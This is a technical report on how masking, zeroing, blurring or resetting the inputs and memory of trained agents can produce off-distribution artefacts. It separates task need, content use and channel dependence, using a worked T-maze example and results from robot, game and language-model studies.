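# Off-distribution artefacts when masking or ablating the inputs and memory of trained agents

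## Agents, their memory, and ways of removing information

To find out what a trained agent relies on, researchers often cover part of its view, shorten its history or wipe its memory, and then watch its behaviour. A removal is any such intervention meant to deprive the agent of some information. It can also give the agent an off-distribution input, meaning an input, or a combination of input and memory, that never or almost never occurred in training. That alone can make the agent behave oddly. An off-distribution artefact is the part of a behaviour change that occurs because the altered input is unfamiliar, rather than because information is missing.

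The agents in this report play video games, steer robot arms or defend computer networks. Most are neural networks that learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a numerical reward) or by imitating demonstrations. Acting over time complicates experiments that remove information, because the agents carry memory from one moment to the next and their actions affect what they encounter later.

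### Policies, observations and partial observability

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action. The policy is the function that turns what the agent observes and remembers into that action. It is usually a neural network, and it often outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network's weights. A removal test keeps those weights fixed and changes only the inputs or the memory.

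In the standard formulation, which Wang, He and colleagues (2025) give in *POPGym Arcade*, the environment has a full state sₜ, and the agent receives only an observation oₜ that depends on it. The task is partially observable if oₜ leaves out something the agent needs for a good decision. For example, a single frame of an Atari video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Four consecutive frames show the direction. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that researchers usually treat four frames as complete information.

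Other tasks need a longer memory. *MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must lift the cup hiding a cube after someone has shuffled several identical cups. No recent frame shows which cup is the right one, so the robot must have kept track of it since the cube disappeared.

In principle, the best policy for such a task depends on every past observation and action. That record grows with each step, so designers use three main methods to give agents a memory of limited size.

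### Three forms of memory

The simplest form of memory is a stack of frames, in which the network receives the last k observations as one large input and nothing older. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, gave one of their agents a stack of ten puck observations, covering about 200 milliseconds. The agent controls a simulated robot arm that defends an air-hockey goal, making 50 decisions a second. In the main test, the puck's position disappears from its observations for up to 400 milliseconds. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, this agent saved 86.0% of shots, while a comparable agent with no memory saved 44.4%.

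A recurrent network instead carries a fixed set of numbers from one step to the next, the hidden state h. At each step the network computes

hₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)

and chooses its action from the result. The hidden state usually starts an episode at a fixed value, often all zeros, and every later value mixes the new observation with what was there before. The recurrent agents of Fan and Obst carried 64 numbers and saved about 98% of shots in the same test. Several recent robot systems store their memory in small matrices that the system rewrites during the episode, known as fast weights. For a removal test these play the same part as a hidden state.

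A transformer, the type of network behind language models, uses its context window as memory. The window is a list of past inputs, up to a maximum length, and the network recomputes how much weight to give each entry at every decision. Once the list is full, the oldest entries drop out. Some agents combine a context window with a recurrent state. Park and colleagues' system, for example, attends directly to the last eight frames and holds everything earlier in a recurrent state.

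These forms of memory differ in how long an unusual input can affect the agent. Wang and colleagues added random noise to a single observation in a recorded episode of a pole-balancing game. In their recurrent agent, the disturbance was still large enough to change the preferred action 50 steps later. They expect a frame stack or a transformer to recover once the noisy frame leaves the window, but they did not test this, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

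### What each removal does to the numbers

"Masking" or "ablating" can refer to quite different operations, so it helps to say what actually enters the network.

The crudest way to mask part of an image is to cover it with a patch of constant colour. The tester slides an n × n square across the frame and sets every pixel under it to one value, commonly black. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes this procedure alongside several alternatives. The numerical value of black depends on preprocessing. If the network takes brightness between 0 and 1, black is 0. If the pipeline first subtracts the average colour, black is negative and 0 is the average colour, which *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) uses to fill its patches. Setting pixels to zero can therefore mean making them black or giving them the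 average colour.

Samuel Greydanus and colleagues introduced a gentler method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). They mix the original frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ A

Here M is a mask with values near 1 around the chosen spot and near 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blur removes fine detail at the spot but keeps the rough colours. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) replaces the blur with the matching patch of an image averaged over frames from many episodes. A later section discusses the choice of replacement.

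Where the observation is a list of named quantities, testers usually overwrite some of them with zeros, but zero may already have a meaning. In the air-hockey task, the policy receives 19 numbers, including two for the puck's coordinates and one flag for whether the puck is visible. The coordinates and the flag are all zero while the puck is hidden, so the flag distinguishes a hidden puck from one that happens to lie at coordinate zero. Many observations have no such flag. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to protect a simulated company network, representing each computer with four bits. Two of those bits record the attacker's access as none, user or administrator. If a pair of zeros is the code for "none", zeroing the feature gives the agent the input for "no attacker" instead of withholding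 the attacker's position.

Truncating the history means keeping only the last n observations. For a context window, this shortens the list, unless the tester pads the empty places with zeros or copies. A recurrent network has no list to shorten, so the tester instead starts from a blank hidden state and runs the network over only the last n observations. Park and colleagues did this at every decision, with n = 8.

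The remaining removals act on the hidden state directly.

| Removal | What happens to the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Zeroed once | At one chosen step k, zeros replace hₖ₋₁. Normal updating resumes at once. |
| Reset periodically | Zeros, or the starting value, replace it every m steps. With m = 1 the agent never carries anything forward. |
| Frozen | From step k on it keeps the value hₖ. New observations no longer enter the memory. |
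| Swapped | The value recorded in another episode replaces it, once or at every step. |

Fan and Obst reset their agent's state once, when the puck disappeared. In *T4CT*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2026) reset the fast weights of a robot policy before every call (the m = 1 case). Park and colleagues froze the memory at the end of an introductory video, so that it held the demonstration but nothing the robot did afterwards. They also replaced the memory before each decision with one from the corresponding point in a different episode of the same task.

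The same operations can be applied to agents that work in text. A coding agent whose context window has filled up can carry on from notes it saved in files. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) compared such agents when their notes were left intact, blanked, or replaced with notes from another task in the same environment. Blanking the notes cut average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with the other task's notes cut it by 11.5.

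The result of a test can depend on how the tester removes the memory. Park and colleagues compared three methods on a single trained model with a normal success rate of 57.3%. Success fell to 26.8% when they rebuilt the memory from eight frames, 39.5% when they froze it and 36.6% when they swapped it. Freezing and swapping had similar effects on average, but which did more damage depended on the task. On tasks that require counting repetitions, success was 13.0% with a frozen memory and 42.0% with a swapped one. On tasks that refer back to earlier events, such as the order of placements in the video, it was 57.0% with a frozen memory and 28.0% with a swapped one. This is probably because a frozen memory still holds the right demonstration but has no record of the robot's progress, while a swapped memory holds the wrong demonstration but records a plausible amount of progress.

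### One recorded step or a whole episode

After the removal the tester has to measure something, and there are two common choices.

One is to compare the policy's output at a single recorded step. The tester records an ordinary episode, picks a step t, and runs the policy twice, with the original observation and memory and with the altered pair (õₜ, h̃ₜ). A natural measure of the difference is

D = ½ Σₐ |π(a | oₜ, hₜ) − π(a | õₜ, h̃ₜ)|

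where π(a | …) is the probability of action a. D is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two outputs have no action in common. For continuous actions, such as arm movements, testers measure the distance between the two movements instead. The attraction of the method is control, since nothing differs between the runs except the removal. Na and colleagues used it on a robot that must pick the cube whose colour it saw earlier. They kept the observation and the policy's random noise fixed and swapped in the memory of a different colour. Their policy followed the new colour in 95% of cases. A comparison policy with the same kind of memory and a more conventional training method followed it in 16%.

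The alternative is a closed-loop test, in which the altered agent keeps acting and its changed actions affect what it sees next. This test measures the change in reward or in the percentage of episodes that succeed. When Na and colleagues reset the memory before every call, the success rate fell from 85.6% to 33.2% on one set of tasks and from 78.4% to 1.3% on another.

Closed-loop scores can magnify small effects. Suppose a removal causes a wrong action on only 2% of steps, and one wrong action ruins the episode. Over 100 steps the agent succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Errors can also build up gradually, when a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next action is worse. Fan and Obst observed this without removing anything. They trained a small network to copy a skilled agent, using only episodes that the skilled agent had controlled. When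 the copy played by itself with the puck always visible, it saved 67.1% of shots. After a round of extra training on situations that such copies had reached, the figure rose to 98.7%. So part of a closed-loop drop may come from situations that the agent reached only because of its first few errors.

The two measurements can also disagree. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, built pairs of histories that end in exactly the same present but call for different choices. In one task, the robot had to choose the tray for a block. Swapping the memories changed the robot's movement in all 24 pairs but never changed its choice of tray. A one-step test that counts any change in action would have reported an effect every time. In another task, they replaced the memory early in an episode. The next movements pointed to neither target, but all 24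 continuations later settled on the target that the new memory encoded, an effect that a one-step test would have missed.

### The T-maze example

An invented example set in a T-maze, a corridor with a junction at the end, will help keep these distinctions apart. Tao and colleagues trace the T-maze to Bakker's 2001 work on long-term recall in recurrent networks. Researchers still use it in many variants. Tao and colleagues use a corridor of length 10, and *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) uses one of up to 80 cells. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent passes through a chain of T-mazes and must replace the old cue with a new one each time.

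In the version here, the agent sees a cue in the first cell, left or right with equal probability. It then walks down a corridor where every cell looks the same and turns at the junction. A correct turn scores 1, while a wrong turn or running out of time scores 0. As in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), the network's cue input is +1 or −1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. A separate flag marks the junction.

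The agent's hidden state is a single number that starts at 0 and follows the rule hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + cueₜ. It becomes +1 (left) or −1 (right) in the first cell and keeps that value along the corridor. At the junction the network computes a score of 2h for turning left, −2h for turning right and 1 for waiting, and takes the action with the highest score. When h = +1 the scores are 2, −2 and 1, so the agent turns left, and when h = −1 it turns right. The agent succeeds in every episode, and its hidden state at the junction is never 0.

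Now a tester zeroes the hidden state at the junction. The scores become 0, 0 and 1, and the agent waits. Since the cue is now 0, the hidden state stays at 0 and the agent keeps waiting until time runs out, so success falls from 100% to 0%.

An agent that had never seen the cue could do better than that by picking a side at random, which would succeed half the time. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), a simulated agent with no working memory learned to do this in a T-maze. It guessed at random and did not go to look at the cue.

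### Rival explanations

A tester normally sees only the scores, not the computation inside the network, so a drop from 100% to 0% has two possible explanations. The agent may have used the hidden state to know which way to turn, so removing the cue left it with no basis for a choice. Or the removal may have produced a hidden-state value that never occurred at the junction in training, and the network happens to output "wait" for that value. Both may contribute, in unknown proportions.

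The same problem arises in real results. When Fan and Obst reset their agent's memory as the puck disappeared, its save rate under a 400-millisecond blackout fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. They attribute the fall to the agent losing what it had retained about the puck. But the puck is visible for the first 100 milliseconds of every episode in their task, so in ordinary play the agent does not encounter a hidden puck with a blank memory.

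An unchanged score is ambiguous too. Suppose a different T-maze agent still turns correctly every time after the tester zeroes its hidden state. The hidden state may have played no part in the turn, or something else may have supplied the same information. For example, if an agent keeps to the left side of the corridor after a left cue, its position at the junction indicates which way to turn. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a T-maze designed to rule this out. The maze prevents the player from acting on the cue during a delay, then moves the player to the exact centre of the corridor.

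Fan and Obst's tests of the air-hockey agent with the ten-frame stack included pairs of shots that look the same when the puck vanishes but head for opposite sides of the goal. By the end of a 400-millisecond blackout, the stack has held no visible puck position for about 200 milliseconds. The agent still saved 94.6% of these shots, compared with 50.9% for the agent without memory. The arm's position, the agent's earlier actions or some other correlation may have carried the missing information, but Fan and Obst do not establish which.

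## What it can mean that an agent relies on something

The claim that an agent relies on its memory can mean at least three things. Task need means that no agent could do as well on the task without the remembered information. Content use means that this agent would act differently if its memory held something else. Channel dependence means that the network needs some ordinary signal from its memory to work properly, whatever the signal's content. A removal test can support one of these claims without bearing on the others.

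### Task need

Let X be the information in question, Z everything else the agent can observe or remember, and J(π) the average score of a policy π. The task need for X is

N = max J(π with X and Z) − max J(π with Z only)

Each maximum is over all possible policies, so N does not depend on the trained agent. In the T-maze, the best success rates with and without the cue are 100% and 50%, so N is 50 percentage points. In a signposted maze, where a sign at the junction repeats the cue, an agent can succeed every time without remembering anything, so N for the remembered cue is 0. Task need therefore depends on what other information is available, as well as on the information itself.

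The idea comes from decision theory. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation material if the best attainable utility falls when the decision-maker can no longer see it. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender has no bearing on grades in the invented cohort, so hiding it does not reduce the best predictor's accuracy, but hiding the school can.

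Task need can change within an episode. Na and colleagues computed a version of it for their robot's training by subtracting the lowest prediction error achievable with memory from the lowest achievable without it. When five coloured cubes appeared, a linear classifier given the current images and the robot's state identified the demonstrator's target only 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Two frames later it was right 97% of the time, because the arm was already moving towards the target. Memory was therefore useful mainly in the first frames of the movement.

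Task need can also be measured in steps. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) lists two memory lengths for a range of common tasks. The first is the length that makes the environment Markov, meaning that older history doesn't improve predictions of what comes next. The second is the shortest memory that allows the best score, which can be much shorter. For example, in a maze where the agent must find an object that matches one it saw earlier, remembering that object is enough if the agent can observe its own position.

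Task need is never negative, because a policy can always ignore information, but a particular agent can do worse with the information than without it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that consult stored notes. Compared with an empty memory, the notes can help a given agent, make no difference, or do harm, because the agent may use them badly.

### Estimating task need from trained agents

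Researchers can't search through every possible policy for a video game, so they estimate task need by training agents with more and less information and comparing their scores. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information score higher than otherwise roughly equal agents with less. They illustrate this with the game Battleship. The least informed agent sees only whether its last shot hit. A second agent sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is what an agent with a perfect memory would know. A third also sees the ships. An agent that learns to use memory well should be able to match the second agent, but often won't be able to match the third.

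Keeping everything else equal is hard. Tao and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots, hiding either their positions or their velocities. On two of the tasks, recurrent agents that saw only positions outperformed memoryless agents that saw the full state. Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, so the difference must come from the networks or from how well they learned. They also found that scores changed with the width of the network and the number of environment copies run in parallel, so they recommend settings for each task and advise testers to keep them the same for every algorithm.

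Wang, He and colleagues built this kind of comparison into ten games in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (ICML 2026). Each game has a fully observable and a partially observable version, which have the same underlying rules, rewards, controls and image size and differ only in what the image shows. In their Battleship, the player moves a cursor around a grid and fires at cells. The full version shows the results of all earlier shots, while the partial version shows a shot's result only when the cursor is on that cell.

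Comparing scores with and without memory gives a rough estimate of how much a task needs memory. On the easiest Battleship setting, a network without memory scored 0.70 in the full version, which shows earlier results, and 0.20 in the partial version, which hides them. A network with a recurrent memory called an LRU scored 0.69 in the full version and 0.67 in the partial one. Memory therefore raised the score by about 0.47 in the partial version and did not raise it in the full version.

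### Content use

Content use is a property of one trained agent. It is the expected distance between the agent's action probabilities under two ordinary values of the information, x and x′, with everything else held at z:

C = E[ D( π(· | x, z), π(· | x′, z) ) ]

D is the output distance defined earlier, which runs from 0 to 1. "Ordinary" means that training produced both x and x′ together with z. At the junction of the T-maze, changing the hidden state from +1 to −1 switches the agent from always turning left to always turning right, so C is 1. In the corridor the agent walks on either way, so C is 0. The average of C over ten corridor steps and one turn is 1/11. The average can therefore be small even when one decision depends entirely on the information, so it matters which steps the tester includes.

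Everitt and colleagues define a related yes-or-no concept, in which a policy responds to a variable if setting that variable to some value would change the decision in at least one situation. The definition sets no minimum on how often the value occurs. By this definition, the T-maze agent responds to its hidden state, because it waits instead of turning when the state is zeroed. Content use excludes this case because the hidden state is never 0 at the junction.

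The restriction leaves C undefined in some cases. One example is the agent mentioned earlier, whose side of the corridor matches the cue. Training never produced its left-hand position together with a memory of the right cue, so there is no ordinary pair to compare.

An agent can also respond to information that the task does not require. Wang and colleagues looked for this in the fully observable versions of their games, where the current image is enough to choose well. They defined a measure called recall density. It starts from the network's value estimates at the end of a stretch of play, where Q(a) is the estimated future reward after action a. The share of influence belonging to the observation at step t is

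δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂oₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂oᵢ‖₁

The numerator measures how strongly tiny changes to the pixels at step t would alter the estimates. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all steps, so the shares sum to 1. Wang and colleagues then rescaled time in every episode to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the shares.

Observations from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial influence in every fully observable game and for every type of memory tested. A network that used only what it needed would have been influenced only by the latest observation. The earlier observations had this influence even though the networks had a direct connection that let the current image bypass the memory. The researchers call this pattern value smearing, and they found it with three training algorithms.

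This is good evidence that the agents are sensitive to history they do not need, but it does not show content use. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in pixels, whereas content use concerns the difference between two values that occur in ordinary play. Value estimates can also shift without changing which action has the highest value. Because δ is a share, it does not measure the size of the total influence. Wang and colleagues' noisy-frame experiment does not establish content use either, because a noisy frame does not occur in ordinary play.

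### Channel dependence and mere presence

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a clear example of channel dependence. It examined a few internal numbers that are far larger than the rest and almost the same for every input. When the researchers set these numbers to zero in two versions of the language model LLaMA2, the models' text predictions became drastically worse. When they set the numbers to their average values instead, performance did not drop. Because these numbers hardly vary, they can carry hardly any information about the input. The models depended on their usual size, which acted as a kind of fixed offset in the calculations.

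All three meanings of reliance differ from presence, which means only that the information can be read from the network. Researchers test for presence with a probe, a small model trained to predict the information from the network's internal numbers. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can be highly accurate on properties that a model does not need for its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a check that Elazar and colleagues introduced, also in 2021, in which they deleted the information a probe had found and measured the model's behaviour afterwards. They found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how important the information was for the task. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that an internal state can hold relevant information in a readable form and still have no effect on the system around it. For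 instance, Na and colleagues' comparison policy often reached for the wrong cube even when its memory retained the cue.

Five invented T-maze agents show that an agent can have some of these properties without the others. The original agent and the guesser are in the plain maze, and the other three are in the signposted maze. The last column gives the success rate before and after a tester zeroes the hidden state.

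| Agent | Task need for remembered cue | Content use | Channel dependence | Probe can read cue | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: remembers the cue and turns accordingly | 50 points | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% → 0% |
| Guesser: hidden state is always 0, picks a side at random | 50 points | No | No | No | 50% → 50% |
| Lane-walker: its memory of the cue decides which side of the corridor it walks on, but it turns by the sign | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | 100% → 100% |
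| Gated: hidden state is always 1, turns by the sign only if that value is above 0.5 | 0 | No | Yes | No | 100% → 0% |
| Hoarder: stores the cue, never consults it, turns by the sign | 0 | No | No | Yes | 100% → 100% |

The gated agent loses its entire score when its hidden state is zeroed, although that state is identical in every episode and contains no information about the cue. The lane-walker acts on its memory, since it walks down the middle when its state is zeroed, but its score does not change. Content use is the only property in the table that requires presence, because an agent cannot act on a remembered cue that its memory does not contain.

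### From a lower score to a claim of reliance

The usual reasoning behind a removal test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The removal took away one piece of information and no other.
2. It changed nothing else about what the network received.
3. The score fell.
4. Therefore the agent relied on that information.

The first premise holds for the original T-maze agent, whose hidden state contains only the cue. Most hidden states contain much more. Park and colleagues' robot, for example, held both the demonstration and its own progress in memory. A removal can also take away too little. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total only if the replacement value is statistically independent of the original input. A replacement chosen to resemble the original in most respects fails that condition and may let some of the information through.

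The second premise is the weakest. A network must always receive some value, so the tester has to supply a replacement, which the network processes like any other value. Li and Janson distinguish two ways this can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of what the original value contributed, while spoofing is the effect of what the replacement adds. The replacement may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining signals and produce internal activity that never occurred in training.

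They also put an upper limit on how much damage deletion can account for. For each component of a network, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Any constant, including zero, is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. If zero does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, which had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the component's average value, and 17.7% as much as its value from another randomly chosen sentence. Most of the damage measured by these common methods therefore did not come from lost information. Even the best constant may do some spoofing, so the true share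 for deletion could be lower still. The proportions may well differ in agents that act over time.

The same calculation applies to the T-maze. If the tester sets the hidden state at the junction to +1 in every episode, the agent always turns left and succeeds half the time. This constant contains no more information about the cue than zero does, but it lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points instead of 100.

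The third premise is the easiest to check, though a small drop in the score may be due to chance. With 100 test episodes and a true success rate of about 50%, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate by around 5 points. The score is also an indirect measure of what the agent does, as the lane-walker shows.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion is correct in the sense of content use, because the agent acted on the information when it had it. The premises do not establish task need. An agent in the signposted maze might turn by memory and never look at the sign. Removing its memory would lower its score, although an agent that read the sign could solve the task perfectly without memory.

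### The baseline check

A comparison with another agent can show when the second premise has failed. Let S be the agent's normal score, R its score after the removal, and B the score of a competent agent that never had the information. The drop splits into two parts:

S − R = (S − B) + (B − R)

An agent without the information can still score B, so if R is lower than B, lost information alone cannot explain the drop. At least B − R points of the drop must have another cause. In the T-maze, S is 100, B is 50 and R is 0, so losing the cue accounts for at most 50 of the 100 lost points.

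Those 50 points could be an off-distribution artefact, but they could also have other sources, such as channel dependence. The agent recovers to 50% when its hidden state is +1 in every episode, so any ordinary value would restore those points. The network may use the size of the hidden state to tell whether a cue has arrived, and wait to turn until one has. In that case, the drop reflects something real about how the agent works. The score would be the same if training never shaped the network's response to 0 and another training run might as easily have produced a left turn there, but then the waiting would be a pure artefact.

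The other source is specialisation. An agent that always has some information is never trained to act without it. An air-hockey defender that never sees the puck might learn to keep its arm in the middle of the goal. A defender that nearly always sees the puck has little reason to learn this, so it could score lower than the first when the puck is hidden, even if a flag correctly marks the puck as hidden.

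Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, trained agents with memory to balance a pole on a cart, a task in which the current observation contains nearly everything needed. The agents performed worse when restricted to that observation, but lost information can explain very little of the drop. They think the likely cause is a shift away from the inputs seen in training, because agents trained with a full history had adapted to using the previous observation as well. The drop would then reflect a mixture of specialisation and unfamiliar input. Wang and colleagues' results support the view that the history is worth little here, since the memory-free network and the LRU both scored 0.99 in the easiest fully observable version of their own pole-balancing game.

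The check can reveal an artefact, but a score above the baseline does not rule one out. For example, Fan and Obst's air-hockey agent still saved somewhat more shots after its memory reset (50.2%) than their agent with no memory (44.4%). The check shows nothing unexplained here, but the reset agent could rebuild some memory afterwards, which could have masked an artefact. A poorly trained baseline can also hide an artefact, because it lowers B and makes the unexplained part look smaller than it is.

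The baseline agent should also differ from the tested agent only in the information it has. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of adding a memory to a network that didn't need one. They call the resulting change in score the memory bias, and on average it was negative for every type of memory they tried. In an extreme case, the easiest version of Tetris with the full game visible, the memory-free network scored −0.23, while all seven networks with memory scored about −0.99. A tester who used the memory-free network as the baseline there would find that it outscored even the intact agent. A safer baseline has the same architecture as the tested agent, including memory, and trains from the start with the information missing.

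## Occluded frames and zeroed input features

A network must always receive some value, so a tester who covers part of a frame or zeroes a feature is still giving the agent a specific input, which may have its own meaning.

### What a zero or a black patch can mean

When an agent's input is a list of named quantities, the meaning of a zero depends on what each number measures. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft and observes eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its two velocities, its tilt, its rate of rotation and a contact flag for each of its two legs. The landing pad lies at the origin, so a zeroed position means the craft is at the pad. Zeroed velocities mean it is not moving, a zeroed tilt means it is upright, and a zeroed flag means the leg is off the ground. Each of these values is common in ordinary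 flights, but all eight together describe a craft motionless at the pad with neither leg touching it, which ordinary flights hardly ever produce.

A patch that masks part of an image can add false information through its colour and leave some true information in place through its outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a photo classifier often labels a prairie grouse as a black grouse when black fills the masked part of the picture. For some objects, such as sunglasses, accuracy held up surprisingly well under black and grey masks, apparently because the classifier could recognise the object from the shape of the hole.

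In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They divided photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With half the squares black, the predictions had shifted towards a few unrelated categories, including mazes, cartons and crossword puzzles, which a photograph with scattered black squares slightly resembles. Lost content does not explain these errors well, because the predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant squares first.

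A vision transformer doesn't need a fill for removed parts of an image, because it turns each square of the image into a separate token and can run with some tokens missing. When the researchers left out the tokens for the removed squares, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 do need a fill, because they require a complete grid of pixels. Most agents that play video games from the screen also use convolutional networks.

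Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *VLA-Trace*, on robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. They blocked the image tokens from the part of the network that computes the action. This lowered the average success rate of one policy, π0.5, by 95.9 percentage points. Blocking the instruction tokens at the same stage lowered it by only 1.3 points, so the blocking operation doesn't break the policy by itself. However, an image takes up many more tokens than an instruction, and the policy always had images in training, so some of the larger drop may still come from how unfamiliar the missing input is.

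### One removal, several fills

The T-maze shows how much the choice of fill can matter. Suppose a tester overwrites only the cue in the first cell, which is normally +1 or −1. The new number becomes the agent's hidden state. At the junction, the agent turns if that number is above 0.5 or below −0.5, and otherwise waits.

| What replaces the cue | Hidden state at the junction | Success |
|---|---|---|
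| Zero | 0 | 0% |
| The average of all cues | 0 | 0% |
| Random noise (bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) | Varies | About 31% |
| +1 in every episode | +1 | 50% |
| The cue from another random episode | +1 or −1 | 50% |
| The true cue at 60% strength | +0.6 or −0.6 | 100% |
| The true cue at 40% strength | +0.4 or −0.4 | 0% |

Zero, the average, the noise, the constant and the other episode's cue all contain no information about the true cue, so their results differ only because the network responds differently to each value. With noise, for example, the hidden state falls outside the waiting range in 62% of episodes, and the agent then turns the correct way half the time.

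Weakening the cues is like blurring a frame. Both weakened cues still identify the correct direction perfectly, yet the agent succeeds every time with one and never with the other. Similarly, a blur can ruin the behaviour without removing the information, or leave the behaviour intact because it removed too little.

If two fills both remove the information completely, lost information cannot explain a difference between their scores, as with Li and Janson's best constant. A score that changes with the fill is therefore a sign of an artefact. Matching scores are weaker evidence that there is no artefact, because both fills may have the same fault. In the T-maze, filling with zero and filling with the average both give 0% because the two are the same number, which never occurs in the first cell. An average image can also be unfamiliar, since it shows each moving object as a faint smear over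 all the places it has been.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, used a simulated robot with one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist, and replaced the scene camera's image with either black or noise. On tasks where the scene camera had moved from its usual position, the robot completed 80.5% with both cameras working, 66.6% with the black image and 69.7% with noise. In a smaller test with the camera in its usual position, black, grey and noise gave results within 5 points of each other. The drop is therefore not specific to black, although all these fills are far from a normal camera image.

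Inpainting fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the surroundings, which avoids hard edges but changes the apparent contents of the scene. Shi and colleagues did something similar, replacing parts of the robot's view with background. Replacing the target object lowered π0.5's average success by about 76 points. A robot that has to pick up an object from an apparently empty table will probably fail even if the picture looks natural. When they erased the whole robot from its own camera view, the policy OpenVLA lost about 69 points, compared with 48 when they erased the target. They conclude that OpenVLA depends heavily on seeing the robot. But a camera view without the robot's arm is also a strange input, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

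The fill can also change which parts of an image seem important. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a common explanation method, with eight different fill colours. LIME switches off regions of an image in many combinations and ranks them by their effect on the prediction. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under two different colours agreed hardly more often than randomly chosen regions would. Any importance map made by covering parts of an image could have the same problem.

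### Saliency maps of Atari agents

A saliency map is a heat map of the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus and colleagues made some of the best-known maps for game-playing agents by altering one small region of the frame at a time. Earlier researchers had covered regions with a grey square, but Greydanus and colleagues objected that the square adds colour and edges, and might, for example, make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. They wanted a change that removes information while adding as little as possible.

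They chose the blur described earlier. In the game Pong, blurring the spot where the ball is spreads out its pixels, which should make its exact position less certain. Their frames measured 80 × 80 pixels, and the effect of the mask faded with distance from its centre, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. For a blur centred at (i, j) at time t, the score is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u(I₁, …, Iₜ) − u(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖²

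Here u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities, and I′ₜ is the blurred frame. The double bars mean squaring the differences and adding them up. The researchers computed S at every fifth pixel and enlarged the result to cover the frame. They made a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of future reward.

The score S can be high even where the blur has no effect on behaviour. If a blur raises every number in u by the same amount c, the action probabilities don't change, but S equals nc²/2 for n actions. With six actions and c = 1, S is 3.

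Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to explain how successful agents played. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and hardly needed to watch the ball. But the agent had a recurrent memory, and the blur affected only the latest frame. The hidden state may already have contained the ball's position and direction, in which case blurring one frame would remove little information.

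In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score from behind it. The map of estimated reward began to highlight the tunnel's location within a single frame and continued until the tunnel was finished. In Space Invaders, the maps appeared to show the agent picking out individual aliens before shooting at them.

The researchers also tested the method on agents for which they knew an important input. They trained agents to imitate an expert and added pixels to the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The two groups looked alike in play, but their maps clearly differed in all three games. In Breakout, 31 students compared the two kinds of agent. After watching ordinary videos, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust, and 58.1% did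 so after seeing the maps. This is good evidence that the method can find an input on which an agent relies heavily, but it doesn't show that everything the maps highlight matters to the agent.

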